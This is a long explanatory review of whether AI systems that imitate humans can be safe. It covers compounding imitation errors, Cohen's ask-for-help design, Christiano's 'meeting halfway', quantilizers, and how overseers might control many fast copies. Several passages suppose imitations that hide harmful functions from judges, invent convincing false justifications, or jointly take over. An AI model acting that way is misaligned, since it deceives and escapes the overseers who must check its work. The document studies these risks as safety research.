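Several readers of *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that humans, and therefore their imitations, might not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. One of them had written elsewhere about these "human safety problems" but still thought the proposal was worth investigating.

Copies of a human imitation would be in unusual circumstances from their first day. If operators ran a thousand of them, each a hundred times faster than a person, the group would do about 270 years' worth of thinking every day. To each copy, a colleague who took an hour to answer an email would seem to have taken about four days. No group of people has ever lived like that, so no recording shows how one would behave.

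Ordinary life also restrains people in ways that have little to do with their character. A corrupt official has to sleep, needs allies who might betray him, fears prison and will eventually die. A recording of an honest official's behavior does not show how much of her honesty depends on these limits. A copy has no body to imprison, and it could have a thousand allies who think exactly as it does. If her restraint came mostly from her circumstances, a perfect copy would lose it when those circumstances changed, because she would have too.

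Cohen is probably right that well-adjusted people would not kill everyone even in a very strange situation, but in this situation they would also have unusual ability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith is less pessimistic in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025). He agrees that even minor flaws in human-like motives would matter in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. But he thinks developers don't need to build such systems, and he is less worried about AIs of intermediate ability with more limited aims. A household that stops work at six is closer to these more limited AIs, unless its operators choose people for their drive.

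A commenter on Mijic's post raised a related worry that copies which are harmless individually might behave unexpectedly as a group, as a pile of sand looks stable until one more grain starts an avalanche. Mijic answered that a group of accurate copies is like another pile of the same well-mixed sand, which may collapse, but no more often than the human pile would. This is a good reply for a government in which each official has one copy working at human speed. But a thousand fast copies of one household would lack the variety of a well-mixed pile, and there is no equivalent human group to compare them with. If one member of the household has a blind spot about a certain kind of fraud, all the copies of that member would miss it, while a human team would probably include someone who noticed it.

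Grilo expected the change to be gradual, with many imitations held by many owners and none able to suddenly dominate the rest. Operators could keep it that way by adding copies slowly and watching what the first few do, but they would give up some of the speed and numbers that made the plan attractive.

### Whom to copy

A machine that perfectly copies a dangerous person is also dangerous. Mijic openly accepts that if a human would kill you given the chance, the copy must do so with the same probability to pass the test.

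Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Cohen and Hutter in May 2024, called their argument "extremely naive" because, he wrote, some people want humanity to die out or want most of it dead. His examples included terrorists and radical environmental activists. He argued that once many groups can train advanced systems, some of those systems will imitate such people. Grilo replied that these groups could not afford the leading models. He put the cost of Google's Gemini at $630 million and expected the best-funded developers to stay well ahead. He also thought that far fewer people would try to cause human extinction than call for it.

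Cost is less of an obstacle if someone else has already paid for the training. If a system like Cohen's learned from many labelled households and one of them was violent, anyone who controlled the label could make the system imitate that household.

The choice of people also changes how the risk is spread. Suppose one person in 100,000 would help to kill everyone, given the opportunity. A million copies, each of a different person picked at random, would include about ten who would help. A million copies of one randomly chosen person would almost certainly include none, but there is a one in 100,000 chance that all million would help. In the first case, the other copies might stop the ten.

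Cohen wanted to choose the people to imitate carefully, preferring happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. This helps with the household's own ambitions, but it doesn't settle who gives the instructions. An earnest employee will refuse to help with a murder, but she may not notice that the hundred harmless tasks she completed this week were parts of a plan she would have refused to join.

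Ordinarily decent people may be good enough to copy. One commenter on Mijic's post said he would call an AI aligned if it shared the values of his sexist uncle, who was otherwise a decent man. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues more generally that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. The post adds that these AIs would need good social motives, which nobody knows how to program. Imitation has an advantage here if the operators can identify people who already behave decently, because the AI can copy them without anyone having to program the motives.

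References and past conduct show fairly well how a candidate for an ordinary job treats a junior colleague or handles other people's money, but they can't show how she would behave with a thousand fast copies of herself and command of a police force. Another commenter on Mijic's post had once proposed scanning a single good person and making that person a virtual king. In the discussion, he accepted that if many copies held power, the organisation itself would have to be good, and he suggested a virtual version of the US Constitution.

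## What goes wrong when an imitation falls short of the human?

No imitation will copy a person exactly, so its safety depends on how it differs from her. Most differences would probably make it useless long before they made it dangerous. But an imitation that lacks her skills may copy her mistakes instead. It may also drift into situations where no record shows how she would act, or cause harm that no judge would notice.

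### Copying the wrong part

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano explained why he considered copying people a seriously flawed approach to AI safety, though he thought it more sensible than it first appears because a perfect copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do." A machine that can't match a person at some things can't copy her exactly, even if it is far better than she is at others, so someone has to decide which inexact copy is best.

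In his example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time and takes about three seconds. In the other 5% of trials, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as she does. Its owner would like it to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. But by several natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is a robot that fails every time.

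The table compares three possible robots with the person. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average KL divergence of two policies from an equal mixture of both, which keeps it finite. For the three distance measures, a lower number means a closer match.

| Robot | Chance of doing the same as the person | KL(robot‖person) | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Total variation distance | Total variation distance if nobody sees the speed |
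|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.593 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Succeeds slowly 95% of the time | 0.25% | infinite | 0.658 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Always succeeds slowly | 0% | infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 0.05 |

The robot that always fails does something the person does one time in 20, so its KL divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0. A single slow success in a million trials would make the divergence infinite, because the person never succeeds slowly. Jensen–Shannon divergence is also lower for constant failure, though by a smaller margin. This matters in practice because one common way of training a system to fool a distinguisher minimises Jensen–Shannon divergence in the ideal case.

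Christiano also wrote that constant failure would make the robot hardest to tell from the person, which is not quite right for the best possible judge. Total variation distance is 0.95 for every rate of slow success up to 95%, so this judge would be right 97.5% of the time about a single trial by either of the first two robots. A judge who saw only the finished piles would disagree with Christiano completely, since she could not tell the second robot from the person at all. Which robot is the best imitation therefore depends on what the designers choose to measure.

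Cohen replied to the example in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*. He didn't see why a good enough predictor of human actions would fail to do what we want. He accepted that an imitator could go wrong in this way if it had too few recordings or a poor method of prediction, but he expected it to learn every human skill it was capable of learning. He called the complaint that the robot should simply get the blocks stacked "just a wish for safe AGI." He added that anyone who could show that a more capable method was safe should use it instead.

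Cohen's preferred objective was the KL divergence with the person as the source, which is the one that imitation learning minimises. But this doesn't rescue the robot. If it can never stack the blocks quickly, that divergence is infinite whatever it does, and gives the designers no way to choose. Suppose instead that practice lets it succeed quickly in at most 1% of trials. Training then tries to maximise this sum:

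0.95 × ln(probability of fast success) + 0.05 × ln(probability of failure)

The learner does best by setting the first probability to 1% and the second to 99%. It gains nothing by succeeding slowly, because the recordings contain no slow successes. Cohen's answer therefore works only if the learner can reproduce the person's policy, as he assumed in the idealised version of his proposal.

Christiano suggested a partial solution, recording the person while she operates the robot by remote control. She would then have to work within the robot's physical limits, and where she succeeded slowly, the robot could copy her. This doesn't help a robot that has the right body but too little memory or training data to learn her policy. Machines also do many things that people could not do by remote control, so Christiano wanted some AIs to imitate a person who already has other AIs helping her. If engineers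 repeat this step, each new imitator has to match a more capable team and may again fall short.

A robot that knocks over blocks is only a nuisance, but the same mechanism could cause real harm. Suppose a supplier asks for payment to a new bank account. The email program's owner phones to check such requests 95% of the time and pays without checking the other 5%. The program can't make phone calls. It could safely leave the request unanswered, but its owner never does that. Paying without checking is the only one of her responses that the program can reproduce, so a measure that favours the failing robot would also favour the unchecked payment. People's good habits often take more skill than their bad ones, so a less skilled imitation may copy only the bad ones.

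Christiano concluded that imitation doesn't guarantee that an agent will do only what its user would do, and that we shouldn't even want such a guarantee. His fallback was to have the agent maximise either results or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. That brings back the score that imitation was supposed to avoid. He called this fallback the only response that researchers really understood at the time, but still thought it was worth trying to fix direct imitation.

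### Errors that add up

An imitation with all the necessary skills will still make occasional mistakes, and each mistake can change what it sees next. The recordings show only the situations that the human got into. After a mistake, the imitation may face a situation that appears nowhere in them, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total cost can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task. Together with Geoffrey Gordon, they restated the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010):

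J(imitation) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is how often, on average, the imitation chooses differently from the human in the situations the human gets into.

Suppose a copy of Cohen's household makes 1,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 0.0001. If each error meant the loss of one step and had no later effects, the average extra loss would be 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 steps a day. The bound allows an extra loss of up to 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 steps, a thousand times as much.

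The higher figure is possible because ε is an average over the whole day. The copy might make all its errors at the first step, getting that step wrong one day in ten. If it never recovers, it loses all 1,000 steps on those days, an average of 100 a day. Even if the errors are spread evenly over the day, a copy that never recovers from its first one loses about 48 steps on average. Errors can build up in a similar way when a program learns to continue a sequence from correct earlier entries but must later continue from its own. Such a program could make about 47 mistakes in a sequence of 1,000, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues take from earlier work.

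If nobody corrects the copy for ten days, T and the bound are both 10,000, so the bound no longer rules out even a copy that gets every step wrong.

Ross and colleagues saw this problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person steered around a track that floats in space, and a program learned to steer from images of the screen. The program kept falling off the track. Recording more laps did not help, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of its actions. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the imitation often got stuck right against an obstacle, having never seen how to get out.

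Their remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train an imitation on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the imitation act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the recordings, train again, and repeat from the second step.

In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. The program almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. A rival method still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

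With DAgger, the imitation loses roughly uTε extra steps, plus a constant, instead of T²ε. Here u is the most steps that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations that the imitation itself gets into, where it may be higher. If ε is still 0.0001 and the expert can repair any mistake with a loss of five steps, the imitation loses about 0.5 extra steps a day. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the day, u is close to 1,000 and the extra loss can be 100 steps again.

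Mistakes in the racing game were easy to repair because the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but nobody can retrieve an inbox once the email program has forwarded it to a stranger. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the irreversible mistakes that matter most for safety.

The expert also has to give advice about situations that she did not create. Dai raised this difficulty with Cohen about a version of the household proposal in which the real humans sometimes take over. If the imitation has written most of a program, a person who has seen only a small part of it may not be able to give a good lesson in what to write next. Cohen answered that the work could be well documented, and that the person could look up the message that started the project. This seems workable for one project, but a thousand fast copies would produce far more situations than any household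 could review.

### When the growth disappears

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how the errors depend on the number of recordings. They found that the quadratic growth can disappear with the objective that the email program uses, the sum of the log-probabilities of the recorded actions.

The proof by Foster and colleagues considers whole runs instead of single steps. The human and the imitation face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A run without a disagreement has no extra loss, and a run with one has at most T extra. Earlier analyses had shown that the error rate per step falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Foster and colleagues showed that, with log-probabilities,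 the chance of any disagreement in a whole run can also fall in proportion to 1/n.

| | What falls as C/n | Highest extra cost | Recorded days needed for an extra cost of one step a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier analysis | Error rate per step | T²C/n | about 1,000,000 × C |
| Foster and colleagues | Chance of any disagreement in a run | TC/n | about 1,000 × C |

The last column assumes 1,000 decisions a day and leaves out constant factors. C is the logarithm of the number of policies the learner considers, so it is larger for a more flexible learner.

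The improvement depends on three conditions:

- The human's true policy is one of those that the learner considers.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
- The human always does the same thing in the same situation.

If every step has separate parameters, growth with the square of the length returns, and no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it. If the human's choices are partly random, the number of recordings needed can also grow this fast, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that DAgger requires. The owner who accepts six Friday invitations out of ten chooses partly at random, as nearly every real person does.

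Christiano's robot does not meet the first condition, because no policy it can carry out matches the person's. Foster and colleagues have some results for such cases but did not study them thoroughly. A theorem Cohen mentioned in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* relies on the same condition. If the true policy is among the candidates, then with enough data the most probable candidate gives every event almost the right probability, even events far in the future. This would rule out compounding errors, but the theorem as he stated it does not specify how much data is enough. The idealised learner also compares every candidate policy, which engineers cannot do.

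Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with tasks of different lengths, including a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. With the same number of recordings, the imitation's relative performance did not get worse as the tasks got longer, and in BeamRider it improved slightly. Small experiments with text gave broadly similar but less clear results. The expert in the robot and Atari experiments was a program trained by RL, whose behaviour is probably easier to copy than a household's.

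### Typing and steering

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for predictable experts works if the imitation can usually choose exactly the same action as the human. That is possible with keystrokes, but not with the angle of a steering wheel, which the imitation will always get wrong by some fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an initial error of 0.0001 that grows by 10% at each step reaches about 1.4 after 100 steps.

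The result is surprising because it applies even to stable systems, in which the effects of a small disturbance quickly fade. Simchowitz and colleagues imagine two such systems, each with its own expert, who can control that system safely but would destabilise the other. The learner has too few recordings to tell which system it is in. It could keep both systems stable by doing nothing, but that would not be imitation. If it tries to match the expert, it will destabilise one of the systems. In a simulation of a system built to be difficult in this way, doing nothing and moving the controls at random both worked better in the long run than every imitation the researchers trained.

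The proof covers imitations that respond to each situation in a smooth, predictable way. Choosing several actions at once reduced the errors in the simulation, as did *diffusion policies*, which use a generative model to draw actions from a learned range of possibilities. The researchers also proved that simple imitation works well if the recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations. But if a system is unstable when left alone, exponential growth in errors can be unavoidable for any method that learns only from recordings. This is a worst case, and errors did not grow in Foster's walking simulation, which also had continuous actions.

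Cohen's household acts only through a keyboard, so the milder results are the ones relevant to his proposal. They also mostly show incompetence. A kart that leaves the track or a Mario stuck against a wall is not a step towards disaster, and random drift is very unlikely to produce the long series of skilled actions needed to take over the world. The less direct risk is that the further an imitation drifts from the recorded situations, the less reason we have to expect it to do what its human would do there.

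### Differences no judge can see

In 2018, Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's plan for building powerful AI. Christiano hoped to combine many AI assistants into a more capable team, train a new AI to imitate the team, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a good person would be very valuable, but he doubted that an inexact one would keep the properties that made the exact one safe.

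He explained the value of exactness with the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can easily check that the program solves them, and can train an AI to write programs that do, but checking that the program does nothing else is much harder. It might also manipulate the computer's memory so that the hardware sends mobile phone signals, and no test with cubes would reveal that. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid the problem, because its programs would contain hidden functions only as often as hers do.

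In Yudkowsky's view, how much of this protection remains depends on how the imitation differs from the human. An AI that behaved exactly like a slightly less intelligent Christiano would be very unlikely to write a cube solver with a hidden transmitter, because Christiano wouldn't write one and the AI would be no more capable of it than he is. But if we know only that human judges can't tell the AI from a person, we have no guarantee against harms those judges can't detect. Yudkowsky thought these included many lethal ones. He was also pessimistic about requiring the imitation's outputs to be numerically close to the human's, because a clever system could do a lot of damage with tiny changes.

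A tester could look for hidden differences statistically, but this takes an enormous amount of data. Yudkowsky imagined a predictor of human messages that gives one millionth of its probability to harmful messages that people don't send. This leaves less for the messages people do send, so it gives each of them about one part in a million less probability than an accurate predictor would. After a million samples of human behaviour, the evidence against it is only about 2.7 to 1. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million samples. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because, among a million competing predictors, some bad ones would pass by chance. In the plan he was criticising, each sample was a full day of a person's thinking, so 14 million samples would take about 38,000 years of work.

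Christiano guessed that a cleverer method could work with only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor. He described finding one as a tricky maths problem, less frightening than the others they faced, but did not present a solution in the exchange.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could get close to an exact copy in time. He thought it would be easier to beat Shusaku, a famous nineteenth-century Go player, than to imitate his play so well that a scholar could not tell the difference. Similarly, a person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. A machine that passed a really strict Turing test would need every human ability the test could reveal, in addition to its own, so it would probably be more intelligent than anyone on Earth. Its builders would need to trust a very powerful AI before they could use it to make safe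 imitations.

This argument is much stronger for exact copies than for machines that only pass as human. GPT-4.5 passed five-minute tests without being more intelligent than every human, but GPTZero, a commercial detector, could identify most of the machines in those conversations. So far, copying people exactly has proved harder than beating them at many tasks, as Yudkowsky expected, while fooling them for a few minutes was easier.

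Christiano accepted most of this. He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plan did not depend on it. He expected his imitations to "mess up all over the place," and wanted to ensure that being much less intelligent than a human would not make them unsafe. In his view, an AI becomes hostile because something in its training selects for behaviour that serves a harmful aim, not by chance, so the task is to avoid that kind of selection.

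To catch hidden harms, Christiano wanted a more capable overseer with some insight into how the weaker system reached its decisions. He also wanted methods for finding situations where a system was most likely to behave badly. He thought both were hard problems but saw no reason yet for great pessimism. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

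Much of the disagreement is about where a hidden harm would come from. A careless imitation of a programmer may leave a security hole that no reviewer notices, so hidden harm doesn't require a hostile system. But an accidental hole is a much smaller danger than a transmitter that some part of the system put there deliberately. Yudkowsky shows that a Turing test with human judges can't rule out the transmitter, but not that an imperfect imitation is likely to build one.

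A researcher who had discussed this with Christiano imagined humans trying their hardest to help aliens without causing a catastrophe. We would misunderstand many details of the aliens' culture. The researcher at first doubted that we could help them safely, but later came to think that we probably could, because there are few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are fairly easy to recognise in advance. If this is right, an imitation could be wrong about many human preferences and still avoid the worst outcomes.

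### Slightly wrong values

Dai argued that an imitation needs an accurate model of human values to be safe, while an RL system can be dangerous with a very crude one, because it only has to understand that people want different things than it does and will probably resist its plans. Cohen replied with four reasons why he did not consider moderate errors about values particularly dangerous, apart from the possibility of a hidden planner inside the imitation.

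He thought, first, that an efficient imitation would be unaware of its remaining errors. To know how its values differed from a real person's, it would need an accurate model of the person as well as its own values. But if it had that model, it could predict the person more simply and accurately by using the model alone. This is a good reason to doubt that a copy would secretly plot against its operators, but a copy can also do harm while sincerely believing that it is acting as its human would.

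Cohen also thought that the errors would be too small to cause a catastrophe. An RL system whose score leaves out human life will ignore human life. For an imitation to be equally indifferent, training would have to produce a model of people who don't care whether anyone lives, which would be an extreme mistake about almost any household. Another commenter was less confident, because a recording shows only the values that people have had occasion to act on. Perhaps the household cares about having real experiences but never needed to say so. A powerful imitation might then put everyone into a virtual reality without telling them, a very large error that the recordings would not reveal.

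His third reason was that the operators would stay in control and could reward the imitations for doing tasks that humans can do. If everyone was fairly happy, an imitation would have to be very different from a human to organise a rebellion against everybody's interests.

Cohen added that even imitations in charge should pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, because people do. This depends on the system having learned the laziness as well as the goals. In the same thread, David Krueger, whose argument about perfect planning Cohen and Hutter later rejected, suggested that neural networks may learn in sudden jumps. A network might learn to plan before it learns the shortcuts and limits of human planning. If so, a partly trained imitation could be more dangerous than one that had learned less, and engineers should not use the system during that period of training.

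Dai's main reply was about the number of imitations, since Cohen had said that seven billion would be enough to monitor everyone on Earth. Dai asked why it wouldn't be a potential existential catastrophe if they had inhuman values and could take over the world together. Cohen answered that the operators would have powers any dictator would envy. They could watch everything the imitations did, control all the information they received, and make them happy using only a little computing time. He thought controlling the imitations would be more like keeping power over a large human population, which governments have managed before, than like the usual problems of AI safety. He conceded that it would already be close to a catastrophe if the imitations were conscious and felt imprisoned, though he thought careful design of the training data could prevent this.

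Dai did not think history offered a very robust way of keeping such power. He also worried that it might corrupt the values of the real people who held it.

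## Can an imitation that falls short be designed to stay safe?

An imitation that falls short can probably be designed to stay safe, at least in theory. The best guarantee applies to a system that lets a human decide whenever it is unsure what the human would do, but its inventors had no practical way to build it. Other designs are easier to build, but they depend on a judge who can recognise harm or on an imitation that is already very accurate.

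### Asking for help

In the thread under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen described an imitation that never quite finishes training. At each step, either the household or the program acts. The program assigns a probability to every candidate policy and revises these probabilities only when the household acts. Before each step, it estimates how much it would learn from the household's action. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, ε, the household acts. Otherwise, the program does what it expects the household would do.

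The program asks its owner when her answer would teach it how she tends to act, which isn't every time her next action is hard to predict. If it is certain that she accepts six in ten Friday invitations, it can't predict her next reply, but it would learn almost nothing from seeing it, so it answers by itself. It would ask if half its candidate models of her predicted that she nearly always accepts and the other half that she nearly never does.

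The expected gain is an average of each candidate's distance from the program's overall prediction, weighted by the candidate's probability, w:

expected gain = Σ w(candidate) × KL(candidate‖program)

None of these terms can be negative, so the household's own term can't be larger than the total. When the expected gain is below ε, it follows that:

KL(household‖program) < ε / w(household)

If ε is 0.0001 and the program gives the household's true policy a probability of 10%, the limit is 0.001. If that probability is one in a million, the limit is 100, which is too high to be useful. The household is also the source in this divergence, so the email program that forwards the inbox one time in a thousand would score only about 0.001.

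Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replaced the threshold with a more cautious rule:

1. Give each candidate policy a probability, based only on the actions that the human chose.
2. Keep the most probable candidates. A candidate stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a very small number.
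3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. If the candidates disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the human to choose.

Suppose two candidates remain for the Friday invitations, and the owner really follows candidate A.

| Reply | Candidate A | Candidate B | Program, on its own | Program, including the owner's answers |
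|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 60% | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Decline | 30% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| Ignore | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The program asks the owner 10% of the time. It never ignores an invitation on its own, because under candidate B she never does. Likewise, the program won't forward the inbox without asking if even one remaining candidate rules that out. As long as the human's true policy is among the remaining candidates, the program never chooses an action on its own more often than the human would. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy always stays among them, where w is now the probability the program gave the true policy at the start.

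The program also has to ask the human less often over time, or it would only pass work to the human. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step, even over an infinite run. Suppose the limit were 1,000. The program could then ask at most 100,000 times on average in a million steps, or 10% of the time, and at most 1% of the time in a billion steps, though it might never stop asking altogether.

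Another theorem shows that if a bad event would be extremely unlikely with the human always in charge, it is also unlikely with the program in charge. The table shows why this depends on how often the program asks. The owner's answers add to the program's own choices, so an action can become more likely by a factor of up to 1 plus the asking probability, as when acceptance rises from 60% to 66%. These factors multiply over successive steps, so a program that asked 10% of the time for 100 steps could make a bad event up to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely, raising a one-in-a-million risk to 1.4%. The risk grows more slowly once questions become rare.

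The DAgger training method also uses expert advice, but gets it only after the imitation has made its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds in a world that never restarts. They contrast a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has a single car.

They tested their method in a small simulation of a travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by making four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The program considered about half a million candidate policies for the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, roughly 4% of the restaurant requests, and no client ever quit.

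This result is much better than the theorem guarantees. If all the candidates start out equally likely, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of the cubed asking probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this example, but the sum would be only 32,768 even if the program asked at every step. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound exists.

The guarantee also requires the true human policy to be one of the candidates, which they admit is often unrealistic. Someone has to choose α without knowing the probability the program initially assigns to the true policy. And the program can't carry out the full calculation for a real person. In 2019, Cohen argued that approximating the decision to ask would make an imitation less capable but not unsafe. That seems right only if the approximation makes it ask too often, because a program that underestimates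 its uncertainty will act when it should have asked.

People also have to be available to answer questions. If a thousand copies of the household made a million decisions a day in total and asked about 1% of them, the real household would receive 10,000 questions a day.

### Meeting halfway

Asking for help is most useful when the imitation can't predict what the human would do. Christiano's block-stacking robot can predict that the person would finish in three seconds, but it can't move that fast. If it asked for help whenever it couldn't copy her, she would have to do all the stacking herself.

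Christiano proposed that the person should instead change how she works, so that the machine can copy her. He called this *meeting halfway* and gave names to the three parties:

- **Hugh**, a human, always completes the task. Subject to that, he tries to make the evaluator mistake him for the AI.
- **Arthur**, the AI, tries to make the evaluator mistake it for Hugh. It gets no reward for completing the task.
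- **Eva**, the evaluator, is another learning system, which looks at their work and tries to tell who did it.

The human and the machine each pretend to be the other, whereas in a Turing test only the machine pretends. In the blocks example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds to match Arthur. Arthur could no longer do well by always knocking over the pile, because Hugh never fails and Eva can tell a finished pile from a collapsed one. If Eva can't tell Hugh and Arthur apart, Arthur must be completing the task.

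The training can also get stuck. Hugh may be unable to look any more like Arthur without failing at the task, or Arthur may be unable to look any more like Hugh. Christiano said the method can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of the two can do, meaning whatever both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. This may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving.

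In another of his examples, a program learns to play a video game from a human who sometimes collects a star, which the program can't do. Eva learns that anyone who collects a star is human. If the program tries to collect stars, it may score very few points, although it could have matched the human's score in other ways. With meeting halfway, the human looks at what Eva has learned and stops collecting stars, but still tries to score well.

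This would also help the email program that can't phone a supplier to check a new bank account, and so may learn to pay without checking. If the owner demonstrates the job without using a phone, she will leave the request unpaid and flag it for later, which the program can copy.

Arthur never gets a reward for what happens in the world. Hugh chooses how to achieve the result, and he is unlikely to choose a catastrophic method. If Arthur does something with obviously terrible consequences, Eva can treat that as a sign that the action wasn't Hugh's. This protection depends on Eva's ability to recognise harm, and she might miss Yudkowsky's hidden transmitter.

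Hugh also needs to understand what gives him away. With blocks, he could probably learn this by trial and error. With a long piece of writing, Eva might rely on thousands of small statistical differences that no person could imitate deliberately. Christiano thought Eva might have to explain its judgements, or Hugh might need AI assistants of his own.

In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen said the scheme seemed more like "getting the worst of both worlds," or at least no better than ordinary imitation. This follows from his assumption that the imitation can learn to do what the human does, in which case slowing her down only wastes her ability. But Christiano designed the scheme for machines that can't do what she does, and for them succeeding slowly is clearly better than copying her failures perfectly.

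### Judging only what matters

Much of the difficulty in imitating someone comes from details that nobody cares about. If the email program writes "okay" where its owner writes "ok", training will spend some of its limited capacity on correcting this. jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, suggested scoring an imitation more heavily on the kinds of behaviour that matter. (jessicat is Jessica Taylor, who was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

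In her simplest example, a person answers a question with a number. The program learns only the average and spread of the person's answers, then draws its own answers from a bell curve with those values. She also proposed adding this kind of score to the usual one, so that training rewards the program both for predicting exact actions and for getting the important features right.

Ignoring the other details can be dangerous. Suppose the owner refuses a refund half the time and pays exactly £1,000 the other half. The average is £500, and the spread, or typical distance from the average, is also £500. A program that draws from a bell curve with the same average and spread would produce a negative amount about 16% of the time and more than £1,000 another 16% of the time, so nearly a third of its answers would fall outside the owner's range.

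In Taylor's less trivial example, the program infers what reward a person seems to be seeking, then runs a somewhat random RL system that seeks the same reward. This may copy the person's aims much more efficiently than learning every habit. But it also brings back a system that pursues a score, and the habits it leaves out may be the ones that kept the person from going too far. Similarly, jessicat wrote that the safety of selective measures was unclear because an AI that does a task differently from a human may be doing it dangerously.

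In the same 2019 thread, Cohen said he didn't much like relying on similarity measures, because so much depends on how someone defines them. The designers have to decide in advance which differences are harmless. Spelling differences are easy to judge, but designers might mistake an employee's habit of waiting until morning to answer an angry email for an irrelevant delay.

An imitation can also learn to give reasons for what it does, which gives the judge more to examine. Christiano described how this might work for the board game Go. Occasionally, instead of playing, the AI proposes a move and a justification. A human does the same, and the judge tries to tell which proposal is the human's. Training then makes the AI's moves and reasons harder to distinguish from the human's.

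Reasons can show what actions alone don't. Go players often avoid a long chase called a ladder because a distant stone would let the opponent escape. Since they never play the chase, a record of their moves contains little evidence that the stone mattered, but a player can explain this in one sentence. A justification may also expose a mistake, such as a belief that a group of stones is safe when it isn't. And the distinguisher can reject a complicated move if its stated purpose isn't one a human would have.

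Christiano suggested adding a second AI that argues against the proposed move, as a human critic would. Both AIs learn to argue as people do, and neither gets a reward for winning. If people usually win such arguments, the AIs must learn to argue well to pass as human.

It is less clear how much a justification reveals about an AI that already has its own plan. The training rewards reasons that sound like a human's, whether or not they are the AI's actual reasons. Justifications would make an honest imitation easier to correct, but a deceptive one could learn to invent convincing reasons.

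### Improving on the human by a limited amount

A good imitation of an average employee does average work. If its operators want better work, the obvious approach is to have the imitation suggest many actions and choose the one with the highest score. But if the score is poorly designed, the highest-scoring action may be terrible. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work on the problem, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

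Taylor's solution was the *quantilizer*, which works like this:

1. Start with a range of actions and their probabilities, such as those from a human imitation.
2. Rank the actions by their scores.
3. Keep only the top fraction, q, of the total probability.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the original probabilities.

With q = 1, this is ordinary imitation. As q approaches 0, the system comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that the human might take. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. You will probably get a good one, even if you can't tell which apple is rotten. If you instead searched the whole heap for the apple that scored highest on some measure, you might end up with the rotten one.

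Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the bound behind Taylor's guarantee. If D(a) is the original probability of an action and Q(a) is its probability after quantilizing, then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

When q is 0.01, the quantilizer discards 99% of the original probability and scales up the rest by a factor of 100. No action can become more than 100 times as likely, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. If the human would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer would cause it at most one time in 10,000.

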